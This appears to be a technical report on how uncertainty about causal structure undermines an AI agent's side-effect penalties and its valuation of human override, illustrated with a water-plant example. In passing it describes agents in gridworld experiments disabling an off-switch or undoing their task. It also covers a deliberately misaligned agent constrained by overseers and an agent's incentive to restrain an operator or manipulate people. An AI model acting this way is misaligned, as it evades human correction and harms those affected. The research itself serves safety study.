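# Structural uncertainty in causal models and the reliability of an AI's impact estimates

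## What must an agent know to estimate the impact of an action?

An impact estimate predicts what an action will change in the world, including changes nobody asked for. In AI safety research, an agent needs such estimates to limit its side effects and to judge when a human should be able to stop it, which depends on what would happen if nobody did. Both uses require causal predictions, because what an action causes can differ from what has usually accompanied it. The agent may be unsure how strong a causal link is, whether it exists, or which way it runs. The last two doubts are structural uncertainty, which is harder to remove than doubt about strength and easier to overlook.

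In a hypothetical water plant, an AI agent may raise the pump pressure, X, by one unit, but it must first estimate the effect on the leak rate, W. The plant has 10,000 past records of both variables. Each variable is standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

If high pressure strains the pipes, raising the pressure by one unit has the side effect of increasing the leak rate by 0.6 units. But the records would look the same if operators raised the pressure in response to leaks, to keep water flowing, or if old pipes both leaked more and needed more pressure. In either case, turning up the pumps would not change the leak rate, so the side effect would be 0.

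| Causal structure | Equations | Slope of W on X in the records | Effect on W of raising X by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure causes leaks (X → W) | X = U_X; W = 0.6X + U_W | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leaks cause pressure (W → X) | W = U_W; X = 0.6W + U_X | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pipe age A causes both (X ← A → W) | X = 0.8A + U_X; W = 0.75A + U_W | 0.6 | 0 |

The U terms are independent noise, scaled so that every variable has variance 1. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, all three structures produce exactly the same distribution of pressure and leaks. A real plant may combine these structures, with pressure doing some of the damage and age the rest, and the effect would then usually be a different number. We use only the pure cases here to keep the arithmetic short.

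On this scale the slope equals the correlation, and its standard error is √((1 − 0.6²)/9,998), or about 0.008, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.584 to 0.616. A million records would cut the standard error to 0.0008. But the estimated side effect would still be 0.6 or 0, depending on which causal structure the agent assumes, and more records of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty.

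### Models, graphs and interventions

Each structure in the table, with its equations and noise, is a small structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having four parts: the variables inside the model (here pressure and leak rate), background variables that stand for everything outside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes and its background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Pipe age, which nobody at the plant recorded, is a background variable. Because it enters the equations for both pressure and leak rate, it is a latent confounder, an unmeasured common cause.

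A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect but omits the equations. It can't contain cycles, so no path of arrows leads back to its own start. The graph can still represent feedback if it uses separate variables for different times. For example, pressure in a plant might burst pipes in the morning, and the leaks might make operators add pressure in the afternoon. Morning pressure, noon leak rate and afternoon pressure are then separate variables, and all the arrows point forward in time.

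An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines it as replacing the equation for X with the constant x, keeping the other equations and the noise distribution the same, and computing the new values. If pressure causes leaks, the equation for the leak rate is still W = 0.6X + U_W, so the average leak rate becomes 0.6x. If leaks cause pressure, the equation for W doesn't contain X. Setting X removes the arrow from W to X, and the average leak rate stays at 0. If age causes both, the intervention likewise removes the effect of age on pressure, but age still wears out the pipes.

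*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a condition under which an agent can rely on ordinary prediction and doesn't need the causal graph. If the agent conditions on its own action and on the full state of the system, and no unobserved factor affects both the action and the outcome, then the distribution of outcomes given an observed action equals the distribution after taking it. A plain statistical model is then sufficient, given enough logs that meet this condition. The water-plant records don't meet it, because operators chose the pressures for reasons missing from the records, and one of those reasons may have been the leak itself.

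Madapathi also measured how much a causal graph helps, in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables where a planner had to reject actions with unsafe downstream effects. A model with a separate equation for each variable found the true graph in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems. The hardest test on those systems used actions on two variables at once, which never occurred in training. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 is a planner with the true model and 1 is a planner that predicts no change at all. The causal model scored 0.18 and the best rival 0.28. This is a real advantage, but two features of the simulations made the task easier, and the water plant's archive has neither. The training process set a randomly chosen variable from outside on about half of all steps, and every cause came one time step before its effect.

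### Seeing, doing and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each of which applies to the plant. The first is seeing, which here means asking how high the leak rate was on days when the pressure stood one unit above average. It was 0.6 above average under all three structures. The second is doing, which means asking how much the leak rate will rise if the agent sets the pressure one unit higher. It will rise by 0.6 if pressure causes leaks, and otherwise not at all. The third is looking back, which means asking what yesterday's leak rate would have been at average pressure, if the pressure was in fact one unit above average and the leak rate was 1.5. The agent can work out yesterday's noise from the record, change the pressure and run the equations again. If pressure causes leaks, the noise contributed 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so the leak rate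 would have been 0.9. Under the other two structures, it would still have been 1.5.

An action can appear helpful at one level and harmful at another. In a model by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But giving the drug to everyone would produce 25% survival, and giving it to nobody 40%. The results differ because doctors in the model mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps resistant patients and hurts the rest. Neither comparison shows the counterfactual result that the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died.

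Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level of the causal hierarchy leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. Between observation and intervention, this holds without exception. Whatever the true model, another model fits the same observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention. When the variables depend on one another, the proof constructs this other model by having a single hidden variable determine all the others, much as in the pipe-age example. A sceptic can offer a similar explanation for any correlation in observational data.

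An agent can still draw causal conclusions from records. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* that when the graph is certain and the data cover every variable, observation alone determines the effect of every intervention. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the usual form of a causal graph.) They worry about where the graph comes from, because experts would rather debate particular arrows than endorse a complete graph, and algorithms that search for graphs in data often return a set of them. For pressure and leaks, the set includes one graph with an arrow from pressure to leaks and another with the arrow reversed, because the two are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences.

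In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Robustness therefore requires causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent can learn the causal structure without being given it. Richens and Everitt note that the joint distribution of two variables does not in general reveal which causes the other. Their proof also covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as classifying an image, though they expect the result to extend to decisions that change it, such as turning up a pump.

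### Two kinds of doubt

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the strength of the links within a fixed causal structure, while structural uncertainty is doubt about which structure is true. In the water plant example, the 0.008 reflects parameter uncertainty and the gap between 0 and 0.6 reflects structural uncertainty. An agent can have both. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that assigns probabilities to complete causal models, each made up of a graph and its equations. Pure parameter uncertainty is a special case in which the agent is sure of the graph. It revises the equations as results come in, and reconsiders the graph only after a result that no equations on that graph could explain.

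Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the formula that separates the two inside a single estimate. With τ for the effect and G for the graph,

Var(τ | data) = E[Var(τ | G, data)] + Var(E[τ | G, data]).

The expected variance, E[Var], is the average uncertainty within each graph. The variance of the expectations, Var(E), measures how far apart the graphs' estimates are. Suppose the agent gives even odds that pressure causes leaks. The uncertainty within graphs is then 0.5 × 0.008², or about 0.00003, and the uncertainty between graphs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09, about 2,800 times larger. An agent that picks the graph X → W and reports only its standard error gives ±0.008 when the total uncertainty is about ±0.3.

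According to Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, people who make decisions from causal estimates typically ignore uncertainty about the causal structure. Kaptein's example is a job-training programme whose participants find work more often than others. The training may help people get jobs, or people with good prospects may be more likely to sign up, in which case expanding the programme would not raise employment. If a search algorithm assigns a 60% probability to the first explanation, decision-makers conventionally proceed as though it were certain.

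More records do not always help, even when the agent knows the causal structure, so asking whether they would help does not quite separate the two kinds of doubt. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on error that applies even to a learner that already knows which variables cause which. In the worst case, the learner's expected rate of wrong answers about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the observations perfectly. If some combinations of causes never occur in ordinary operation, more observation need not bring that bound to zero. Suppose operators have never run the pumps above a certain pressure. The agent may know that pressure causes leaks and still have no data on leaks above that level. The water-plant example avoids this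 problem by assuming that effects are linear, so that a slope learned at one pressure holds at every other.

Structural mistakes also include leaving a variable out. Halpern and colleagues formalise the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, the bounty leads to hunting, and hunting leads to fewer snakes. The true model also has an arrow from the bounty to snake breeding. The governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he pays the bounty and gets −5. A better estimate of how well people hunt would not have helped. The governor discovered the mistake by acting on it, but an agent that wrongly believed that pressure causes leaks might leave the pumps alone and then never see the evidence against its belief.

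### What is at stake at the water plant

Raising the pressure adds 0.2 to the plant's payoff, and each unit of leakage subtracts 1. If pressure causes leaks, raising it adds 0.6 units of leakage, so the net payoff is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If leaks cause pressure, or pipe age causes both, raising the pressure adds no leakage and the net payoff is +0.2. If pressure causes leaks with probability p, and the other two structures have a combined probability of 1 − p, the expected net payoff is 0.2 − 0.6p. This is positive only when p is below one third.

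Uncertainty about the causal structure matters here because it can change the decision, a condition that Kaptein states in general form. If the gain had been 0.7, acting would have been the better choice under every structure, by either 0.1 or 0.7, and the agent would not have needed to know which structure was correct to make this one choice.

Errors in p affect two quantities. One is the side-effect estimate, the agent's prediction of how much its action will change beyond the task. Formal measures compare the outcome with different baselines, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. At the plant, any of these measures needs a prediction of the leak rate with and without the extra pressure. Harm from side effects tends to occur a step or two downstream of the action. For example, Madapathi describes a coding agent whose database migration is valid and matches the request but silently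 drops a constraint that other services depend on.

The value of the override is how much better the expected outcome is when a human can veto the action than when the agent decides alone. Researchers study this comparison in a model called the off-switch game. The value also depends on p. An agent with p = 0 expects a sure gain of 0.2, so it expects no benefit from a veto. If pressure does cause leaks, a veto would have prevented a loss of 0.4. The agent also estimates the side effect as 0, so one wrong arrow can disable both the limit on side effects and deference to a human, which seem like separate safeguards.

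In this report, an intervention sets a variable from outside, do(X = x), and an override is when a human vetoes, stops or corrects the agent. In everyday English, a supervisor who stops a machine intervenes, but in causal modelling the agent intervenes by setting the pressure. If we used "intervention" for both, "the value of the intervention" could mean the benefit of turning up the pumps or the benefit of preventing the agent from doing so, which are close to opposites.

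## What do measures of side effects ask of a causal model?

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divide the measurement of side effects into three parts: a default world for comparison, a way to measure the distance from it, and a model that predicts what the action will do. In most proposals the agent weights the distance and subtracts it from its task reward:

total reward = task reward − β · d(s_t; s′_t)

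Here s_t is the state the agent has brought about, s′_t is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid side effects. An agent that acts never observes the baseline state, so it has to infer that state from a causal model.

### Four measures and their baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to count the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. A nearby state scores close to 1 and an unreachable one scores 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states s:

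d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. The baseline s′_t can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its last action. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the last of these, the stepwise inaction baseline.

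Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now and pursued that function from then on. With ∅ for doing nothing,

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

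The agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ · Penalty/Scale, where Scale makes the penalty comparable across situations. Because of the absolute value, the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disabled its off-switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not include that gain.

In a later proposal, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks. Each task i has probability F(i) and consists of reaching some goal state. The agent takes N_i steps to get there from its actual state, and a reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode takes N′_i steps:

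bonus = β · D · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^max(N_i, N′_i)]

D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it. Because of the maximum, the agent gains nothing by being better placed than the reference agent. The future-task penalty is the bonus the agent loses by being worse placed. In a world without randomness, this penalty creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

These three measures concern what the agent could still do. Counterfactual harm concerns what happened to someone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, as

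h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where ā is a default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced in this same case, and U is the affected person's utility. Averaging over y gives the expected harm before the agent acts. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while under treatment 2 one patient in ten dies who would have lived without it.

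| Measure | Baseline | Causal question | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (stepwise) | Doing nothing in place of the last action | Which states does the action put out of reach? | Doing |
| AUP | Doing nothing at this step | How much does the action change what the agent could achieve under other goals? | Doing |
| Future tasks | Doing nothing since the episode began | Which tasks would still be possible if the agent had never acted? | Looking back |
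| Counterfactual harm | A default action | Would this person have done better in this same case? | Looking back |

Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning puts prediction and counterfactuals on different levels. According to Naiff and Goel, which level a measure of side effects needs depends on whether its baseline is in the future or the past. Comparing the outcome with a future in which the agent stops acting needs only causal prediction, whereas comparing it with a past in which the agent never acted needs counterfactuals. At the start of an episode, an agent can treat even the second comparison as a prediction. Once events have revealed something about the particular case, such as a customer walking in, the agent has to work out what would have happened in that case if it had never acted.

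### From gridworlds to coding agents

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer. Krakovna and colleagues penalized agents for lost reachability, and when the baseline was the starting state, the agents took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, since that would be irreversible. In another, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Under several penalties that used the inaction baseline, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline prevented both behaviours.

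Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. Planning agents with a perfect model of the environment passed all five tests, and as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough. An agent using relative reachability with the older inaction baseline failed two of the tests, disabling an off-switch in one and returning the vase to the belt in the other. In the 2020 experiments, an agent using a neural-network version of the future-task bonus interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. On the hardest puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. Richens and colleagues applied counterfactual harm to a dose-response model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by 2%.

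*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary value functions with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models, and adjusts the penalty's weight online to hold violations at a chosen rate. In tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on coding tasks, and the method also reduced ethical violations in text-based games. The method removes the need to learn value functions, but the overseers must now supply the causal knowledge. If they all miss the same consequence of an action, they score the action and the baseline alike, and the penalty is zero.

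### One wrong arrow at the water plant

Suppose the designers of the water-plant agent reward it with 0.2 for raising the pressure by one unit and forget to penalize leaks. They add AUP with one auxiliary goal, a low leak rate, whose reward is −W. For simplicity, the agent looks one step ahead, Scale and λ are 1, and pressure and leak rate start at their average of 0. In reality, pressure causes leaks.

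| Step in the calculation | Agent's model: X → W | Agent's model: W → X | Agent's model: X ← A → W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted leak rate after doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted leak rate after do(X = 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AUP penalty | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward minus penalty | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent's choice | Leave the pumps alone | Raise the pressure | Raise the pressure |
| True net payoff | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

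The arithmetic after the second row is correct, but the error enters in that row because neither wrong model includes a causal path from the pressure to the leaks.

A designer who distrusts an agent can normally increase λ, the weight on the penalty. Any λ above one third keeps the pumps at their current setting if the agent's model has the right arrow, but no λ does if the arrow is wrong, because the agent then multiplies λ by zero. The opposite mistake does less harm here. An agent that wrongly believes pressure causes leaks computes a penalty of 0.6, leaves the pumps alone and forgoes a gain of 0.2.

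### Impact incentives

A causal graph can sometimes show, without any numbers, that an agent has no reason to disturb a variable. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if pursuing its objective as well as possible changes that variable relative to the baseline, whether or not the agent intends the change. For an agent with one decision to make, the graphical criterion requires a path of arrows from the decision to the variable and a path from the decision to the agent's reward.

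A decision can change the variable only if the graph has a path from the decision to the variable. There must also be a path from the decision to the reward, because otherwise every decision earns the same reward and the agent does just as well by doing nothing. If both paths exist, there is always a set of equations that fits the graph and produces the incentive. In one such set, each variable along the paths copies the decision, and the agent is rewarded only for departing from the baseline. Deliberately trying to control the variable is a narrower case, in which the path to the reward runs through the variable.

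At the plant, the decision sets the pressure, and the pressure determines the task reward. If leaks cause pressure, no path runs from the decision to the leak rate, and the criterion rules out an impact incentive on leaks. Adding the single arrow X → W creates such a path, so the criterion no longer rules out the incentive, even though the agent's reward doesn't include leaks. The agent raises the pressure to gain 0.2 in task reward, and the leak rate rises by 0.6 as a by-product.

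"Ruled out" holds for every set of equations that fits the graph, while "possible" means that the incentive depends on the numbers in those equations. If the designers included a penalty of 1 per unit of leakage, the graph would still permit an impact incentive, but the agent would leave the pumps alone. Adding an arrow can create paths but never removes one, so the only error a missing arrow can cause is to rule out an incentive that is possible. A cautious reviewer should therefore include doubtful arrows, though a graph with every possible arrow rules out very little.

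The penalty can also give the agent a reason to interfere that is unrelated to its task, as it did for the agent that took the sushi. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define this interference incentive by setting the task reward to zero and checking whether some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. They prove that the future-task bonus with a baseline creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

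### What experiments cannot settle

A randomized trial at the plant would show whether raising the pressure adds 0.6 to the leak rate or leaves it unchanged. AUP requires no more than this effect. Counterfactual harm depends on how the outcome of acting relates to the outcome of not acting in the same case, and no trial shows both outcomes for one case.

Consider a street near the plant that sometimes floods. Engineers randomize the pressure for years and find that the street floods on half of the days at normal pressure and on half of the days at raised pressure, so the average effect is zero. Let q be the probability that a day is one on which the street would flood at raised pressure and stay dry at normal pressure. The Fréchet bounds limit how much two events can overlap when only their separate probabilities are known:

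max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of the less likely one, and if their probabilities add up to more than 1, it must be at least the excess. Let A be "floods at raised pressure" and B be "stays dry at normal pressure". Each has probability 0.5, so q, the probability that both happen, lies between 0 and 0.5. Floods are equally common at the two pressures, so days on which raising the pressure would prevent a flood must be as common as days on which it would cause one. The chance that the pressure changes the outcome on a given day is therefore 2q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

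Two models with the same causal graph can agree on every experiment on a cause and still disagree about how often changing it changes the outcome. Suppose a hidden valve is in position 1 or position 2 with equal probability each day, and the graph has arrows from pressure and from valve to flood. In the first model, normal and raised pressure both flood the street when the valve is in position 1, and neither does when it is in position 2. In the second, position 1 floods the street only at normal pressure and position 2 only at raised pressure. In both models a third, extreme pressure always floods the street, so the arrow from pressure to flood is real in each. Experiments on the pressure would find the same flood probabilities under both models, 50% at normal pressure, 50% at raised and 100% at extreme. Yet moving from normal to raised pressure never changes whether the street floods in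 the first model, and changes it every day in the second.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) opens with a puzzle from website testing. If half of users click on each version of a page, switching to the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that, without further assumptions, data identify the fraction of users harmed by a switch only if, in each group of people who look alike in the data, at least one of the two versions gives everyone the same outcome. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) adds that randomization does not narrow the bounds on this fraction, because it carries no information about the joint distribution of outcomes under the two versions.

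Better measurement helps. Suppose a sensor sorts days into two equally common groups, one with a 90% chance of flooding at either pressure and the other with a 10% chance. Within each group q can be at most 0.1, so the upper bound on the chance that the pressure matters falls from 1 to 0.2. A sensor that read the valve position would show whether the pressure matters on a given day.

Assumptions about the mechanism can also close the gap. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that such probabilities depend on the functions connecting cause and effect even when nothing confounds them, and that the bounds can narrow to a single value under monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. If extra pressure can never prevent a flood, then at this street it never causes one either, because days when it would cause a flood and days when it would prevent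 one are equally common. But the engineers have to justify monotonicity from their knowledge of pipes, since the flood counts fit both models.

Records of ordinary operation can also supply missing information. Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that such records help only when the choice of action depended on how the case would respond. This is confounding, which is normally a nuisance. Imagine that experienced operators could hear the valve, used each pressure on half of the days, and never had a flood. We know from the trial that half of all days would flood at raised pressure. None of those can be days on which the operators chose raised pressure, so they must be all the days on which they chose normal pressure. The same reasoning applies to floods at normal pressure, so the pressure matters every day.

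Shu and Li also prove closed-form bounds for actions and outcomes with many values. The older method needs a linear programme with n^n · n unknowns, or 100 billion for ten values. The closed formula is faster, but where the data and assumptions leave an interval, it gives the same interval. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the graph to shrink the set of models that the bounds must cover.

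The leak rate has this problem too, although the plant's equations have so far hidden it. In W = 0.6X + U_W, one unit of pressure adds exactly 0.6 on every day. A trial would show only two bell curves, centred on 0 at normal pressure and 0.6 at raised pressure, each with standard deviation 0.8. The same curves would appear if the days with the fewest leaks at normal pressure had the most at raised pressure. The daily effect would then be 0.6 − 2U_W, and extra pressure would reduce leaks on about 35% of days. Counterfactual harm counts only added leakage, so its expected value is 0.6 in the first case and about 0.98 in the second.

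Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that cares only about expected utility can ignore how that gain splits into benefit and harm. They argue that the split matters because doctors prefer treatment 1, even though the two treatments save equally many patients. If that preference is right, no objective computed from outcomes alone can capture it reliably. They prove, under mild conditions on the utilities, that for any such objective, some change in the environment makes it favour a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The proof uses pairs of models with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, much like the two valve models.

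When the agent doesn't know the model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm. This guarantees the intended caution but can overstate the harm. For treatment 1 the upper bound is 0.2 and the truth is 0, and at the flooded street the agent would count itself as causing floods on half of all days even though it might be causing none. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default level of utility rather than a default action. In the definition's simplest form, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if the outcome falls below the default and a different action would have produced a better outcome. Applying this definition still requires knowing what another action would have done in the same case.

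### Can learned values replace the causal model?

AUP seems to avoid these problems. Its penalty contains only the values Q_i(s, a) and Q_i(s, ∅), and an agent can learn both by trial and error, without a graph or equations. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges to the correct one. Each value is an average over outcomes, so the penalty doesn't involve the joint outcome.

The argument is sound for an agent that observes the full state and picks its own actions at random while learning. Random choice removes every causal arrow into the action, so what follows the action in the agent's experience is what the action causes. But AUP misses effects outside what it measures. At the flooded street, with the valve hidden, the average flood rate is 0.5 with or without the extra pressure, so the penalty is 0 even if the pressure changes which days flood.

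The convergence proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state an unlimited number of times. This does no lasting harm in a gridworld, where a broken vase is whole again at the start of the next episode. At the plant, however, the agent can learn the value of raising the pressure only by raising it, which is the side effect that the penalty should prevent. Before the first attempt, the agent has only its initial guesses, and if these are equal for acting and doing nothing, the penalty for the untried action is zero. Other learned measures have similar gaps. The 2018 agents treated one state as unreachable from another until they had seen a route, so they could not count the loss of options they had never discovered. In states where the 2020 agents had not yet tried doing nothing, they made the causal assumption that it would change nothing.

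An agent could avoid risky trials by learning from the operators' records. But the records show only what accompanied each pressure, so the agent would learn a penalty of 0.6 whichever of the three structures is true. That penalty is correct if pressure causes leaks and too high otherwise.

Confounding can also hide a side effect. At a second plant, careful operators turn the pressure down where the pipes are old:

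X = −0.75A + U_X  
W = 0.6X + 0.8A + U_W

Raising the pressure still adds 0.6 to the leak rate, but in the records the slope is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, because high pressure coincided with sound pipes. An agent that learns its values from these records computes a penalty of zero, and more records only make it more confident. These records don't meet Madapathi's condition for relying on ordinary prediction. To correct for the confounding, the agent has to know that pipe age, or something like it, belongs in the graph. AUP therefore needs an explicit causal model when the agent can't experiment freely, but not otherwise.

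### Delays, reactions and an imperfect baseline

Even an agent that explores freely needs a model to measure slow effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The value of doing nothing at the first step is calculated as if the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which means disabling the switch at the second step. Waiting therefore looks almost as good as disabling the switch immediately, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The version of AUP that learned without a model failed this test at its standard settings, while the version that passed used a perfect model to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice.

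These simulations, called inaction rollouts, need a causal model with correct delays as well as correct arrows. If extra pressure wears out a pipe that bursts weeks later, a nine-step rollout ends before the burst and shows no difference. The discounted rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues have no fixed cutoff, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss that begins 100 steps later counts only 37% as much as one that begins immediately.

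Even with rollouts, an agent's behaviour depends on the choice of baseline. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but afterwards a broken vase is the default, so it has no reason to close the door. A baseline of doing nothing since the start gives it a reason, but also leads agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that no existing baseline distinguishes the effects of an agent's means, such as the open door, which it should undo, from the results of its task, which it should leave alone. Making that distinction requires knowing which effects lie on the causal path to the purpose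 of the task, and a comparison of states does not contain that information.

Other people's reactions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the agent raises the pressure and an operator responds by opening a relief valve, which floods a field. If the measure counts everything downstream of the agent's action, the agent is penalised for the flood and has a reason to restrain the operator. If the measure holds the operator's behaviour fixed, the agent isn't penalised, and it can avoid penalties by getting people to produce the effects it wants. As a compromise, Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm that passes through other agents less weight than direct harm. To apply this, the agent must know whether the operator opened the valve because of the pressure or would have done so anyway, which is another uncertain arrow in its causal model.

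When the baseline includes chance events, the agent again needs the joint outcome. In another example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the others, so it needs the baseline for the case it is actually in. In a simulator, the programmer can get this baseline by rerunning the episode with the same random seed. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Their algorithm is computable because it draws the actual run and the baseline run independently. But in the flooded street example, independent draws give the same bonus under both valve models.

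Outside a simulator, the agent must also infer the baseline from an imperfect world model. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, which would crash if it did nothing, and almost any damage looks small compared with a crash. In chaotic systems, where small causes have large effects, an accurate model would show every action changing a great deal, so a penalty strong enough to matter would stop the agent from acting. Naiff and Goel would count only predictable effects, but then the size of the measured impact depends on how good the model is.

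Some errors cancel when the agent uses the same model to predict both the actual and the baseline state, but not when it compares an observed state with a predicted baseline. For example, if cold weather adds 0.3 to the leak rate and the model leaves weather out, an agent that does nothing appears to have raised the leak rate by 0.3. It can then lower its penalty by forcing the leak rate back to the predicted value.

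A missing arrow can hide real damage in the same way. Suppose the agent had set the pressure on the day when it was one unit above average and the leak rate was 1.5. With the right arrow, the baseline is 0.9 and the measured impact is 0.6. With either wrong structure, the baseline is 1.5 and the measured impact is zero, even though the leak is plainly visible.

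## What can observation reveal about causal structure?

If the water-plant agent's model has the wrong arrow between pressure and leaks, its penalty won't work, however heavily the designers weight it. The agent can't identify the right arrow from records of pressure and leaks alone, because their correlation is 0.6 whichever way the arrow points. Records of three or more variables contain more information, since a causal graph can imply that two variables stop being related once we hold others fixed.

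### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds among cases that share a value of the third. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling*, use the Markov condition to connect these independence relations to a causal graph. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only the variables it affects can further help predict it.

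Suppose the plant also measures pipe wear, Y, which has a correlation of 0.8 with pressure and 0.75 with leaks. Two chains and a fork fit these numbers, but the collider in the last row, where both arrows point into Y, does not. The figures in that row assume that pressure and leaks each affect wear with a coefficient of 0.6.

| Causal graph | What happens at the plant | Correlation of X and W | Same, among equally worn pipes |
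|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Y → W | Pressure wears the pipes, and worn pipes leak | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reverse chain, X ← Y ← W | Leaks corrode the pipes, and operators raise the pressure on worn pipes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fork, X ← Y → W | Worn pipes leak, and operators raise the pressure on them | 0.6 | 0 |
| Collider, X → Y ← W | Pressure and leaks both wear the pipes | 0 | −0.56 |

In the chains and the fork, pressure and leaks are connected only through wear, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 overall and disappears among equally worn pipes. In the collider, pressure and leaks both cause wear and are unrelated overall. But a badly worn pipe that never had high pressure has probably had many leaks, so the two are negatively correlated among equally worn pipes.

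With 10,000 records, the standard error of each correlation is at most about 0.01, so the agent can reject the collider. More records would not help it choose among the two chains and the fork, because all three imply the same independences.

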